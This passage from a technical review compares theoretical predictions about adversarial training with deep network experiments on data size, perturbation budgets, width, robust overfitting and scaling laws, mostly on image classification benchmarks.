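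Two further experiments each relax one assumption. In the first, Vilucchio and colleagues computed 784 random Fourier features from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST images and used them as the hidden variables. The consistent boundary error again rose with overparametrization, while the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the sample ratio. The inputs were not Gaussian, but the labels came from a linear classifier fitted to the features, so the true rule was linear.

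The second experiment also used Gaussian data, but trained a two-layer ReLU network with 256 hidden units. With 1,000 hidden variables and between 1,000 and 16,000 observed features, the consistent robust error fell as the number of features grew, and the other two errors rose. This suggests that the pattern does not require a linear classifier, though the true rule was still linear.

### Which assumptions matter most

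The Gaussian assumption is probably least restrictive for models with many small weights, because universality then makes the exact distribution of each coordinate unimportant. The assumption matters more for sparse models and for inputs whose overall scale varies.

The assumption of a linear truth has larger consequences because, together with Gaussian inputs, it puts many inputs close to the true boundary, so even the true rule has a high robust error. If people would give nearly all images the same label after a small perturbation, there is a rule with almost no robust error on images, and the 38% floor in the linear example does not apply to them. A trade-off on images would then have to come from something else, such as limited data or a model that cannot represent this rule.

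Universality also does not remove the assumption of fixed features. It can justify replacing given features with Gaussian ones, but it cannot determine which features a network will learn under attack. Vilucchio and colleagues also list feature learning as a limitation of their latent variable model.

Choosing the best training budget from the theory requires knowing the test attack and the data distribution. A moderate mistake about the size of the attack can do little harm. In the running regression example with unlimited data, the best model for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 has a robust risk only 5% above the minimum when the attack's actual budget is 0.25.

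Assuming the wrong norm can increase the robust error more. In the earlier example with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones, the best classifier against ℓ2 attacks has a robust error of 26.2% under an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1, whereas 18.4% is achievable.

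## Deep network experiments on training set size and perturbation budget

Experiments on deep networks can test three predictions of the linear theory. Adversarial training should raise standard accuracy when data are scarce and lower it when they are plentiful. More data should reduce the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The effect of the perturbation budget used in training should depend on the attack norm.

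Most of the relevant experiments date from 2018, two years before the first exact formulas. The theory therefore explains results that were already public, which supports it less than a successful prediction would. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) are an exception. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, they proved that adversarial training can make a linear classifier less robust, then looked for the same effect in networks.

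### Standard accuracy on small and large training sets

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet reduced to a few broad animal classes. With few training images, adversarial training raised standard accuracy, clearly on MNIST and much less on the other two. As the training set grew, the gain shrank and then became a loss, whether training used ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (pixel values from 0 to 1) lowered standard accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%.

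They explained the loss with a data model in which it persists even with unlimited data. One strong feature agrees with the label y with probability p, say 95%. Many weak features have mean ηy and standard deviation 1, and together they determine the label almost perfectly. An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy.

Let A be a classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is right, and B its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is wrong. The standard error is pA + (1 − p)B. After the attack, an input with a correct strong feature looks exactly like a clean input from the other class with a wrong one. The classifier gets it right only where it would have misclassified that other input, so the robust accuracy is at most

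pB + (1 − p)A ≤ (p/(1 − p)) × standard error.

At p = 95%, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 made a linear classifier of handwritten 5s and 7s keep weight only on pixels whose correlation with the label exceeded a threshold, much like the soft-thresholding in the exact theory. It reduced the ℓ1 norm of the weights from 41.1 to 13.7 and raised adversarial test accuracy from 14.95% to 74.65%. The published standard test accuracy of 70.05% for the adversarially trained classifier must be a mistake, since no classifier is more accurate on attacked images than on the same images without the attack.

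In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) also trained on subsets of different sizes, but their results fit the first prediction less well. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the network with the best standard accuracy was usually trained without an adversary.

Regularization might explain part of the difference. Schmidt and colleagues added a strong weight penalty on MNIST to prevent overfitting on small subsets, while Tsipras and colleagues list no such penalty. In linear regression with isotropic inputs, adversarial training improves on least squares but not on tuned ridge regression. If networks behave the same way, a well-tuned weight penalty would remove most of the gain from adversarial training on small training sets. Neither group tested this by comparing adversarial training with standard training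 under a tuned weight penalty.

So the change from gain to loss has good support on MNIST and weak support elsewhere, and the theory came afterwards.

### The claim that robustness needs more data

Schmidt and colleagues originated the claim that robust classification needs more samples than standard classification. They proved it for a Gaussian mixture whose mean μ has length about √d and whose noise has standard deviation σ of order d^¼ in every coordinate. A single labelled example is then enough for a standard classification error of 1%. Under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε, no learning algorithm does appreciably better than chance unless the number of samples n is at least of order ε²√d/log d. The average of yᵢxᵢ succeeds once n is of order ε²√d, so the lower bound is tight up to a factor of log d.

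The proof draws μ at random and asks what the samples reveal about it. An adversary who knows the samples can use the posterior mean of μ as a fixed shift, as in the lower bound for unlimited data. To anyone who has only the samples, the two classes then look identical. The adversary can afford this if no coordinate of the posterior mean exceeds ε, which gives

expected robust error ≥ ½ P(√(n/(σ² + n)) ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε),

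where v is a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions.

In a million dimensions with σ = 20.7 and ε = 0.5, one example gives a standard classification error of about 1%, and three give 0.003%. With three examples, the coordinates of the posterior mean have a standard deviation of 0.083, and the largest of the million is usually about 0.4. Because this is below ε, the adversary can cancel all of them, and every algorithm has an expected robust error of at least 49.9%. The average of yᵢxᵢ needs about 107 examples to reach a robust error of 1%.

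Unlike in the proportional limit, n here is a tiny fraction of d, and the signal grows with the dimension. Both theories still imply that robust error can stay high long after standard error has become small. The effect occurs under ℓ2 attacks as well as ℓ∞ attacks. In the same example, an ℓ2 budget of half the length of μ requires about 184 examples.

Schmidt and colleagues drew nested, class-balanced subsets and attacked the trained networks with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. For each subset size and test perturbation budget, they kept the best result over several training budgets and network sizes, so the curves reflect the data more than any one model. On every data set, reaching a given accuracy took far more training images with an attack than without one. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, enough to show standard accuracy leveling off well before robust accuracy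 did.

On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network correctly classified nearly all the training images under attack, but only 47% of the test images under attack. Its standard test accuracy was about 87% (the paper calls this an error rate, which must be a slip). A linear classifier below the separability threshold similarly has perfect robust accuracy on training data but poor robustness on test data.

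MNIST is a poor guide to other image data here because its pixels are almost all close to black or white. Schmidt and colleagues analyzed a second mixture in which every coordinate is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more samples for robustness, but a nonlinear classifier can first round each coordinate to the nearer of the two values. This removes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one training example is then enough. Adding a fixed thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of training images needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The clearest evidence for the first prediction therefore comes from MNIST, where a network can most easily use thresholding, which a linear model cannot do.

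The prediction that more data narrows the trade-off holds in the sense that both errors can be brought lower, but the loss in standard accuracy at a given budget does not disappear. More data improved the best robust accuracy in all of these experiments, as one would expect if training moves towards the Pareto frontier. But in the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, the difference in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training grew with the sample size. The linear theory allows both results, because a fixed budget that removes noise in a small sample mostly removes signal in a large one. Min and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Chen and co-workers that more data can widen the gap between robust and standard models.

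### Unlabelled data and benchmark results

If robustness needs more samples, it matters whether those samples need labels. Carmon et al. (2019) argued in *Unlabeled data improves adversarial robustness* that unlabelled images help. Clarysse et al. class this as a robust self-training method, meaning one that uses a large set of unlabelled inputs.

The Gaussian example shows why this can work. A classifier built from one labelled example gets 99% of new inputs right. Suppose it labels a batch of unlabelled inputs, and we then average yᵢxᵢ using these guessed labels. The 1% of wrong labels shortens the signal by about 2% and hardly changes its direction, so about 111 unlabelled inputs are as useful as 107 labelled ones. Labels are therefore needed only to solve the standard problem. The argument depends on the first classifier being accurate, which is much harder to achieve for photographs.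 Xing's two-stage method for regression uses a similar idea.

Benchmark results are hard to use as evidence about the effect of training data because the models also differ in many other ways. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024 in RobustBench, a public leaderboard, for ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255, and 20 for ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5. RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks, and records its architecture and whether it used extra training data. *VanillaBench* warns that comparing these models with a leaderboard of ordinary classifiers mixes the effect of adversarial training with that of architecture. Comparing models with and without extra data has the same problem if those with extra data also tend to be larger or trained for longer.

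Fixing the architecture removes one of these differences. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares recent additions to adversarial training on one network, WideResNet-34-10. For two of them, the table gives the standard accuracy and the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks tested, in percent:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
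| EMFF (2025) | 86.1 / 49.1 | 60.3 / 26.2 |
| FTA2C (2026) | 86.4 / 48.1 | 61.1 / 22.1 |

The CIFAR-10 figures are close to the 87% and 47% that Schmidt and colleagues reported eight years earlier. The newer tests include AutoAttack, which is harder to withstand than projected gradient descent alone, so the similarity understates the progress. The network was also fixed, and more data or a larger model could give higher accuracies. CIFAR-100 divides the same number of training images among ten times as many classes. Its lower robust accuracy is consistent with a shortage of data, but the task is also harder without an adversary.

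Subsampling experiments separate the effect of training set size from that of model size better than leaderboards do, but they do not necessarily separate it from the effect of compute. If every network trains for the same number of passes, a larger training set also means more gradient steps. This happened in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Clarysse and colleagues, who trained their networks for 100 passes at each sample size.

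### Attacks aimed at the signal

Clarysse and colleagues asked whether adversarial training could raise the robust error, which it is meant to lower. In their linear model, the first coordinate of an input is yb, where y is the label and b is a fixed distance from the true boundary. The other d − 1 coordinates are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The adversary can move only the first coordinate, by less than b, so no attack changes the true label. They call this a directed attack because it uses its whole budget on the signal.

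When n is below d − 1, training to convergence gives the maximum-margin classifier. Attacking a training point moves it towards the boundary, from b to b − ε_train, and leaves its noise coordinates unchanged. The solution therefore has a weight proportional to b − ε_train on the signal and a weight proportional to γ on a direction in the noise, where γ is the largest margin with which the noise alone can separate the training set. The robust error is

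Φ(−(b − ε_train)(b − ε_test)/(σγ)),

and it rises with ε_train for every test budget below b. The training attack has made the signal look weaker, so the classifier relies more on memorized noise.

One of their simulations uses d = 1,000, n = 50, σ = 1, b = 3 and ε_test = 2.5. The limiting value of γ is then about 4.36, and the formula gives the percentages below. Susceptibility is the share of inputs, whether classified correctly or not, whose predicted label an attack can change.

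| ε_train | Standard error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.9 | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 40.3 | 40.9 |
| 2 | 24.6 | 35.1 | 45.4 |
| 2.5 | 36.5 | 21.3 | 47.7 |

At large budgets the classifier does become harder to influence through the signal, but mainly because it has stopped using the signal.

These results depend on the type of attack. As in the Gaussian mixture, an ℓ2 training budget would leave both errors unchanged as long as the data stay robustly separable. The harm from directed attacks resembles what Tanner and colleagues later found for attacks along the true parameter. Clarysse and colleagues extended their theorem to small ℓ1 attacks, because an ℓ1 adversary puts its whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight, which here is the signal.

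For photographs, they chose perturbations that hide part of the object but leave it recognizable. On CIFAR-10, the adversary could black out any 2 × 2 square. They trained four types of network on 500 images, 50 per class, and checked every possible position of the square at test time. The table gives percentages without and then with adversarial training.

| Network | Standard error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
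| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet34 | 44 → 52 | 50 → 40 | 64 → 66 |
| ResNet50 | 45 → 53 | 47 → 45 | 62 → 68 |
| VGG11 | 40 → 48 | 43 → 34 | 55 → 63 |
| VGG16 | 41 → 50 | 48 → 42 | 60 → 65 |

All four networks became less susceptible and had a higher robust error, as in the last row of the linear example. With a ResNet18, adversarial training helped once the training set was large enough. As predicted from the linear argument, searching more thoroughly for the worst square during training made results worse on small samples.

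The second data set, Waterbirds, has images of water birds and land birds pasted onto random backgrounds. The adversary could brighten or darken the bird, or blur it as if it were moving. Under the lighting attack, adversarial training raised the robust error for training sets below about 200 images and lowered it for larger ones. Under motion blur, it raised the error with 20 images and lowered it with 50. Early stopping reduced the harm but didn't remove it. With 20 images and the lighting attack, the robust error was still 33.5% with adversarial training, compared with 29.1% without.

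This is the best evidence in this area that a linear model can predict something surprising about networks, but the match is incomplete. Once n exceeds about 2d in the linear model, the noise can no longer separate the training labels, and both methods put all their weight on the signal. The model therefore predicts that adversarial training hurts on small samples and makes no difference on large ones, whereas in the networks it eventually helped.

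These experiments also have some confounders. For each sample size on CIFAR-10, all runs used the same random subset, so the differences between runs don't reflect the choice of subset. Clarysse and colleagues tuned the weight penalty separately for each method, and in the table above the penalty for ordinary training was 100 to 300 times stronger. The Waterbirds network had already been trained on ImageNet, so it had seen far more data than the 20 images.

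These results also show a limit of the first prediction, since adversarial training raised the standard error by eight or nine points even with only 500 images. Adversarial training usually helps on small samples because it removes more noise than signal, but an attack aimed at the signal makes it remove more signal than noise.

### Perturbation budgets and attack norms

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets with several perturbation budgets in each norm. The next table lists accuracies in percent, with equal training and test budgets. Without adversarial training, standard accuracy was 99.31% on MNIST and 92.20% on CIFAR-10.

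| Data and attack | Budget | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy without adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 99.36 | 95.05 | 29.45 |
| | 0.2 | 98.99 | 92.86 | 0.05 |
| | 0.3 | 97.37 | 89.92 | 0.00 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 99.41 | 97.70 | 94.67 |
| | 1.5 | 99.24 | 88.59 | 56.42 |
| | 2.5 | 97.79 | 63.73 | 46.36 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 89.64 | 69.92 | 0.99 |
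| | 4/255 | 86.54 | 57.79 | 0.08 |
| | 8/255 | 79.57 | 41.93 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20/255 | 91.77 | 84.70 | 45.60 |
| | 80/255 | 88.38 | 68.69 | 8.80 |
| | 320/255 | 75.75 | 39.76 | 3.30 |

For the isotropic Gaussian mixture, the exact theory predicts that a larger ℓ2 budget should never lower standard accuracy before training collapses to zero, while a larger ℓ∞ budget eventually should. On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy instead falls steadily under both attacks, and by about the same amount at budgets that leave similar robust accuracy, such as 2/255 in ℓ∞ and 80/255 in ℓ2. On MNIST, the smallest budget in each norm raised standard accuracy, but by only 5 and 10 test images out of 10,000.

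The isotropic prediction therefore fails on CIFAR-10. A linear model with unequal feature variances fits the results better, because an ℓ2 budget can then lower standard accuracy too. Unequal variances are also realistic, since pixels in photographs are strongly correlated. But that analysis came years after these measurements, and a theory that allows either sign for the effect on standard accuracy is hard to refute with a table like this one. A better test would measure the variances, use them to predict how each budget in each norm changes standard accuracy, and then train the networks.

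Tsipras and colleagues also trained on batches that were half clean and half attacked, which amounts to minimizing the sum of the standard and adversarial losses. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy rose from 79.6% to 84.7% and robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%. This tradeoff is similar to the one in linear regression, where varying the weights on the two risks traces the Pareto frontier.

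Results on the choice of training budget give the linear theory some further support. Schmidt and colleagues found that the largest training budget they tried gave the highest robust accuracy for almost every test budget. In the linear models, too, the best training budget usually exceeds the test budget when data are limited. Under the theory, this excess should shrink as the amount of data grows, but these experiments do not establish that.

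In a network, a large budget also makes the inner maximization harder, which does not happen in linear models. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training attacks on one small residual network at four ℓ∞ noise levels. On CIFAR-100, training with ten-step projected gradient descent gave AutoAttack accuracies of 23.8%, 15.6%, 10.9% and 4.1%. N-FGSM, which takes less compute, stayed within about a point of these at the first three levels and then dropped to exactly 0%. Such a collapse is typical of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to withstand only the weak attack used in training. In a sweep over budgets that uses a low-compute attack, the collapse could easily be mistaken for a statistical effect of the budget.

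## Deep network experiments on model size and overfitting

In adversarially trained random features models, robustness eventually falls as width grows, but in experiments on deep networks, wider networks are usually more robust, at least when the training settings suit their width. The finding that avoiding interpolation lowers robust error in overparametrized linear models agrees much better with deep network experiments, where stopping adversarial training early greatly reduces robust error.

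### Early experiments on capacity

Mądry and colleagues varied capacity by repeatedly doubling the size of a small convolutional network on MNIST and by making the layers of a residual network ten times wider on CIFAR-10. When they trained the smallest networks against projected gradient descent, the networks learned nothing useful. Larger networks could resist the attack while losing less accuracy on clean images. These results show that a network can be too small for adversarial training, but they don't show what happens at large widths. They are consistent with the random features theory, in which a model needs enough features to represent the target.

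*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) found a reversal in certified training, which minimizes a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, the bound on the robust error fell from 6.51% to 4.79% as the width grew eightfold, then rose to 5.27% at sixteen times the original width. The standard error hardly changed over the last doubling (1.32% and 1.36%). Overparametrization could explain the rise, but so could a looser bound or a harder optimization problem.

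### Wider networks with fixed and tuned settings

The main evidence that width can do harm comes from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* They trained WideResNets, residual networks in which a width factor multiplies the number of channels in each layer. The training objective was

clean loss + λ × (loss under attack − clean loss).

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary adversarial training. Most of their runs used TRADES, a variant in which the second term measures how much an attack changes the predicted probabilities.

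Wu and colleagues also measured perturbation stability, which is one minus the susceptibility that Clarysse and colleagues measured. The table gives percentages for 34-layer networks trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255.

| Width factor | Standard accuracy, λ = 6 | Stability, λ = 6 | Robust accuracy, λ = 6 | Best λ | Robust accuracy, best λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
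| 1 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 | 9 | 48.01 |
| 5 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 | 12 | 55.61 |
| 10 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 | 18 | 56.43 |

At λ = 6, the wider networks are more accurate but less stable. From width 5 to width 10, these two effects nearly cancel, and robust accuracy falls by 0.27 points, which is within the variation between runs. With ordinary adversarial training, it falls by 0.75 points, from 50.87% to 50.12%. In both cases, the networks of width 10 are still more robust than those of width 1.

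Tuning λ reverses the fall in robustness, making the widest network the most robust. The best λ grows with width. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where a larger λ raised the widest network's robust accuracy from 30.48% to 32.98%. Even at λ = 6, widening a DenseNet raised its robust accuracy from 44.79% to 55.51%.

Hassani and Javanmard regard these findings as aligned with their own, but the patterns differ. In their random features model, very wide networks memorize the labels, which makes them stable but inaccurate, while the wide networks of Wu and colleagues are more accurate but less stable. Wu and colleagues' remedy is to give the adversarial term more weight. It would be surprising if this helped a wide network in the random features model, where the adversarial term encourages memorization.

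Wu and colleagues explain the lower stability with a theorem about very wide networks that stay close to their random starting weights. For a network with width m and H layers, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has length at most of order √(mH). This upper bound could grow with width even if the gradient did not. Better evidence comes from their measurements during adversarial training, where the largest gradients they found were larger in wider networks.

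Width Adjusted Regularization is designed to reduce the compute needed to find the best λ for wide networks. The method first tunes λ on a narrow network and records the final ratio of the clean loss to the extra loss caused by the attack. While training a wide network, it raises λ when this ratio is below the recorded value and lowers λ when the ratio is above it. For width 10, the method reached λ = 16.4 and a robust accuracy of 56.46% in 50 GPU hours, including the tuning of the narrow network. A manual search took 192 GPU hours and reached 56.43%.

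### Larger networks on the same data

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin et al., 2020) varied depth and width together on fixed training data. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, first with the standard 50,000 training images and then with 500,000 additional images that another classifier had labelled.

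| Depth | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 | 50.8 / 58.4 | 51.8 / 59.8 | 51.8 / 59.9 |
| 34 | 51.2 / 58.5 | 51.1 / 59.6 | 52.9 / 60.9 |
| 40 | 51.9 / 59.5 | 52.2 / 60.4 | 53.2 / 61.0 |
| 46 | 52.0 / 59.4 | 52.7 / 60.6 | 53.2 / 61.1 |

Ten repetitions of the smallest network had a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, so some differences in the table may be noise. But doubling the width from 10 to 20 helped at every depth, by 1.0 to 1.7 points without the additional images and by 1.5 to 2.4 points with them. Adding depth was often a better use of parameters than adding width. A network of depth 46 and width 15 trained in about the same time as one of depth 28 and width 20 and was 0.7 to 1.0 points more robust.

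These experiments also test whether the best training budget moves closer to the test budget with more data, as it does in linear models. Gowal and colleagues raised the training budget of TRADES from 8/255 to 8.8/255 while testing at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose from 51.91% to 52.80% without the additional images and fell from 59.45% to 59.21% with them. Raising the training budget to 9.6/255 improved ordinary adversarial training by 1.0 points without the additional images and 0.4 points with them. The differences are small but in the direction the linear theory predicts.

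### Scaling laws

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as its size, training data or training compute grows. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) fitted such laws and found that more compute improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran a much larger study on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from generative models, and with few exceptions each network saw each image only once. For perfectly realistic synthetic images, one of their fitted laws is

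L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is a loss that combines clean and attacked performance, N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. E is the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and data.

The loss predicted by this formula always falls as N grows, so the fit alone cannot show whether increasing size does harm. However, the formula accurately predicted the losses on two sets of synthetic images left out of the fit, which would be unlikely if large networks had become much less robust.

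Larger networks do have a disadvantage at fixed compute, because they are trained on fewer images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training compute as the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters, to train a network of 79 million parameters on more data. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was about one percentage point higher, at 71.6%. This result is about how to allocate compute and does not show that the extra parameters were harmful. With more compute, a larger network trained on 500 million samples reached 73.7%.

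For good synthetic data, the optimal number of parameters grows roughly as compute^0.48 and the optimal number of images as compute^0.52. The ratio of parameters to images therefore stays almost constant as compute grows, so models scaled this way never reach the extreme overparametrization in which random features models fail.

The laws also imply that robust accuracy levels off near 90% regardless of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their team and GPT-4 to label the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network. They judged that 727 of these, about 7% of the test set, no longer clearly showed the original class. If people labelled all the remaining test images correctly, average human accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted limit. The sample of people is tiny and the attacks targeted the network, but the result suggests that perturbations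 that cross the true boundary are a much milder problem for these images than in the linear classification example.

Later studies of image models are less direct tests. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) considers networks whose output can change by no more than the input does. More data helped these networks, but the gains eventually diminished unless the network also grew. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the average attack success rate by about 13 percentage points. This result is weak evidence about adversarial training because the average covers mostly random, masked and corrupted images rather than worst-case perturbations, and the models differed in their training data and methods.

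### Language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) covers several model families, attacks and classification tasks. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer training examples but more compute to become robust. Attackers gained more from additional compute than defenders did at every model size tested, although the trend suggests that larger adversarially trained models could eventually favour the defender.

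*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) summarizes this evidence more cautiously. It says that size helps only weakly without adversarial training and more clearly with it, but that the improvement is largely specific to the type of attack used in training. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter reward model (which scores other models' answers) was generally more robust than the 1-billion and 8-billion versions. As far as is known, none of the three had been adversarially trained.

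The language-model experiments show no sign that increasing model size harms adversarial training when the number of examples is fixed. But they are a weak test of the random features theory, because these models learn most of their features from large amounts of other text before adversarial training begins.

The prediction that overparametrization harms robust error is therefore wrong as a general claim about trained networks over the range of sizes researchers have tested. But a wider network can be slightly less robust if one keeps settings tuned for a smaller one.

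### Robust overfitting

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that long adversarial training makes networks less robust on test data while the robust training loss keeps falling, which the paper calls robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the robust test error of a WideResNet with depth 28 and width 10 reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. The next table compares, in percent, the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error and the end of training.

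| Data and attack | Robust error, best → final | Standard error, best → final |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 → 51.4 | 13.9 → 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 → 31.1 | 11.3 → 11.0 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 → 45.6 | 10.2 → 10.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 → 78.6 | 47.3 → 45.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 → 85.5 | 37.0 → 50.5 |

Except on ImageNet, where the final errors varied widely, the standard error fell slightly while the robust error rose. Someone who chose the stopping time by clean accuracy would therefore train for too long. Wu and colleagues also traced robust overfitting mainly to falling stability. Interpolation has a similar effect in the noise-free regression example of Donhauser and colleagues.

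Early stopping recovers most of the robust accuracy lost to overfitting. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and stopped training a smaller residual network when its robust error on them was lowest. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error. With early stopping, ordinary adversarial training performed about as well as TRADES, whose published result had also relied on an early checkpoint. Gowal and colleagues later found that TRADES kept an advantage of about one percentage point when both methods used early stopping.

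A weight penalty was a poor substitute for early stopping in these networks, although ridge penalties and early stopping have similar effects in linear regression. The smaller network's final robust error was 55.2% with the best ℓ2 penalty (an appendix gives 51.4%) and 53.0% with the best ℓ1 penalty. Stronger penalties prevented overfitting but made the network worse overall. Two forms of data augmentation gave lower errors, 48.8% and 49.1%, but early stopping did better still. A weight penalty is still useful alongside early stopping. In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, robust accuracy fell by about five points without one.

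Adding unlabelled images was the only remedy that clearly improved on early stopping alone, with a best robust error of 40.2%. In linear models too, more data reduces the harm from fitting every training point.

The linear theory therefore correctly predicts that avoiding interpolation helps, and the effect is large. The mechanism is less certain, because the linear theorem compares penalized models with ones that fit every training point, whereas the networks get worse long before they fit the training set under attack. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes robust overfitting to label noise created by adversarial training, which would make the problem more like linear regression with noisy responses.

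### Width and the double descent peak

Rice and colleagues also varied the width factor of their 28-layer network up to 20. As the width increased, the robust error at the end of training followed a double descent curve: it fell, rose, and then fell again beyond a width factor of about 5. Doubling the width factor from 10 to 20 lowered the final robust error from 51.4% to 48.8% and the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8%, so the larger network was better both with and without early stopping. Robust overfitting still occurred at every width.

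The best robust error kept falling as the width increased. Early stopping thus removes the peak, as a tuned ridge penalty does in linear regression. Rice and colleagues point out that, unlike in standard training, the peak came well before the networks could fit the training set under attack. In adversarially trained linear regression, the peak also comes before the model fits every training point, but by a smaller margin.

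The peak also depends on the activation function. In the width sweep of *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), it appeared with ReLU but not with SiLU, a smooth alternative. A SiLU network with a width factor of 4 matched a ReLU network with a width factor of 15, though SiLU's advantage disappeared at large widths. The parameter count alone is therefore not enough to predict whether or where a peak will appear.

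In linear regression and random features models, the double descent peak moves to larger models as the perturbation budget grows. No published experiment appears to have tested this in deep networks by repeating a width sweep at several budgets. Rice and colleagues used a single budget, and *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* studied double descent over training time rather than width.

### Why width helps trained networks

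In at least one linear theory, larger models are more robust. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) analyzes a linear model of in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input. For the same permitted increase in standard risk, greater capacity lowered adversarial risk more than stronger regularization, data augmentation or adversarial training did. The mismatch therefore comes from particular features of Hassani and Javanmard's model, and experiments can test some of these features separately.

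Extra data and early stopping are probably not the main reasons wider networks do better. Larger networks are often trained on more data, but width still helped when Gowal and colleagues kept the data fixed. Early stopping removes the double descent peak, but Rice and colleagues found that going from width 10 to width 20 also helped networks trained to the end.

Tuned regularization explains part of the mismatch. Wu and colleagues tried six values of λ for TRADES at each width, which separates the effect of tuning from that of width. Tuning turned a loss of 0.3 points between widths 5 and 10 into a gain of 0.8. It cannot explain the much larger gain between widths 1 and 5, which already appeared at λ = 6. However, their λ weights the adversarial term, whereas the random features model lacks an ordinary penalty on the weights. Isolating the effect of that penalty would require repeating the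 width sweep with and without weight decay.

The budget may also be small compared with the distance between the classes. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues supports this, since most attacked images remain recognizable. But in the random features model, even a budget close to zero makes wide networks memorize, so a small budget probably isn't enough to prevent the harm. A width sweep at several budgets would test both this explanation and the movement of the peak.

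Width has an added benefit when the target is nonlinear rather than linear, because wider networks can represent more complicated boundaries. A robust boundary between photographs of cats and dogs is far more complicated than a linear rule, and the failure of the smallest networks of Mądry and colleagues suggests that limited capacity is an obstacle there. To separate this effect from the other causes, one could train the same networks on the same images, with labels generated by a linear rule, and check whether width becomes harmful.

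The remaining explanation is that networks learn their features. Feature learning also makes it unclear which number in a network corresponds to the number of random features. A WideResNet with depth 28 and width 10 is heavily overparametrized, with about 700 parameters per CIFAR-10 training image, but only 640 features enter its last layer, far fewer than the 50,000 images. A direct test would freeze all layers except the last at their random starting values, train the last layer adversarially at several widths, and compare the results with those of fully trained networks. Yadav and colleagues did not make this comparison, because their random features experiments did not use adversarial training.
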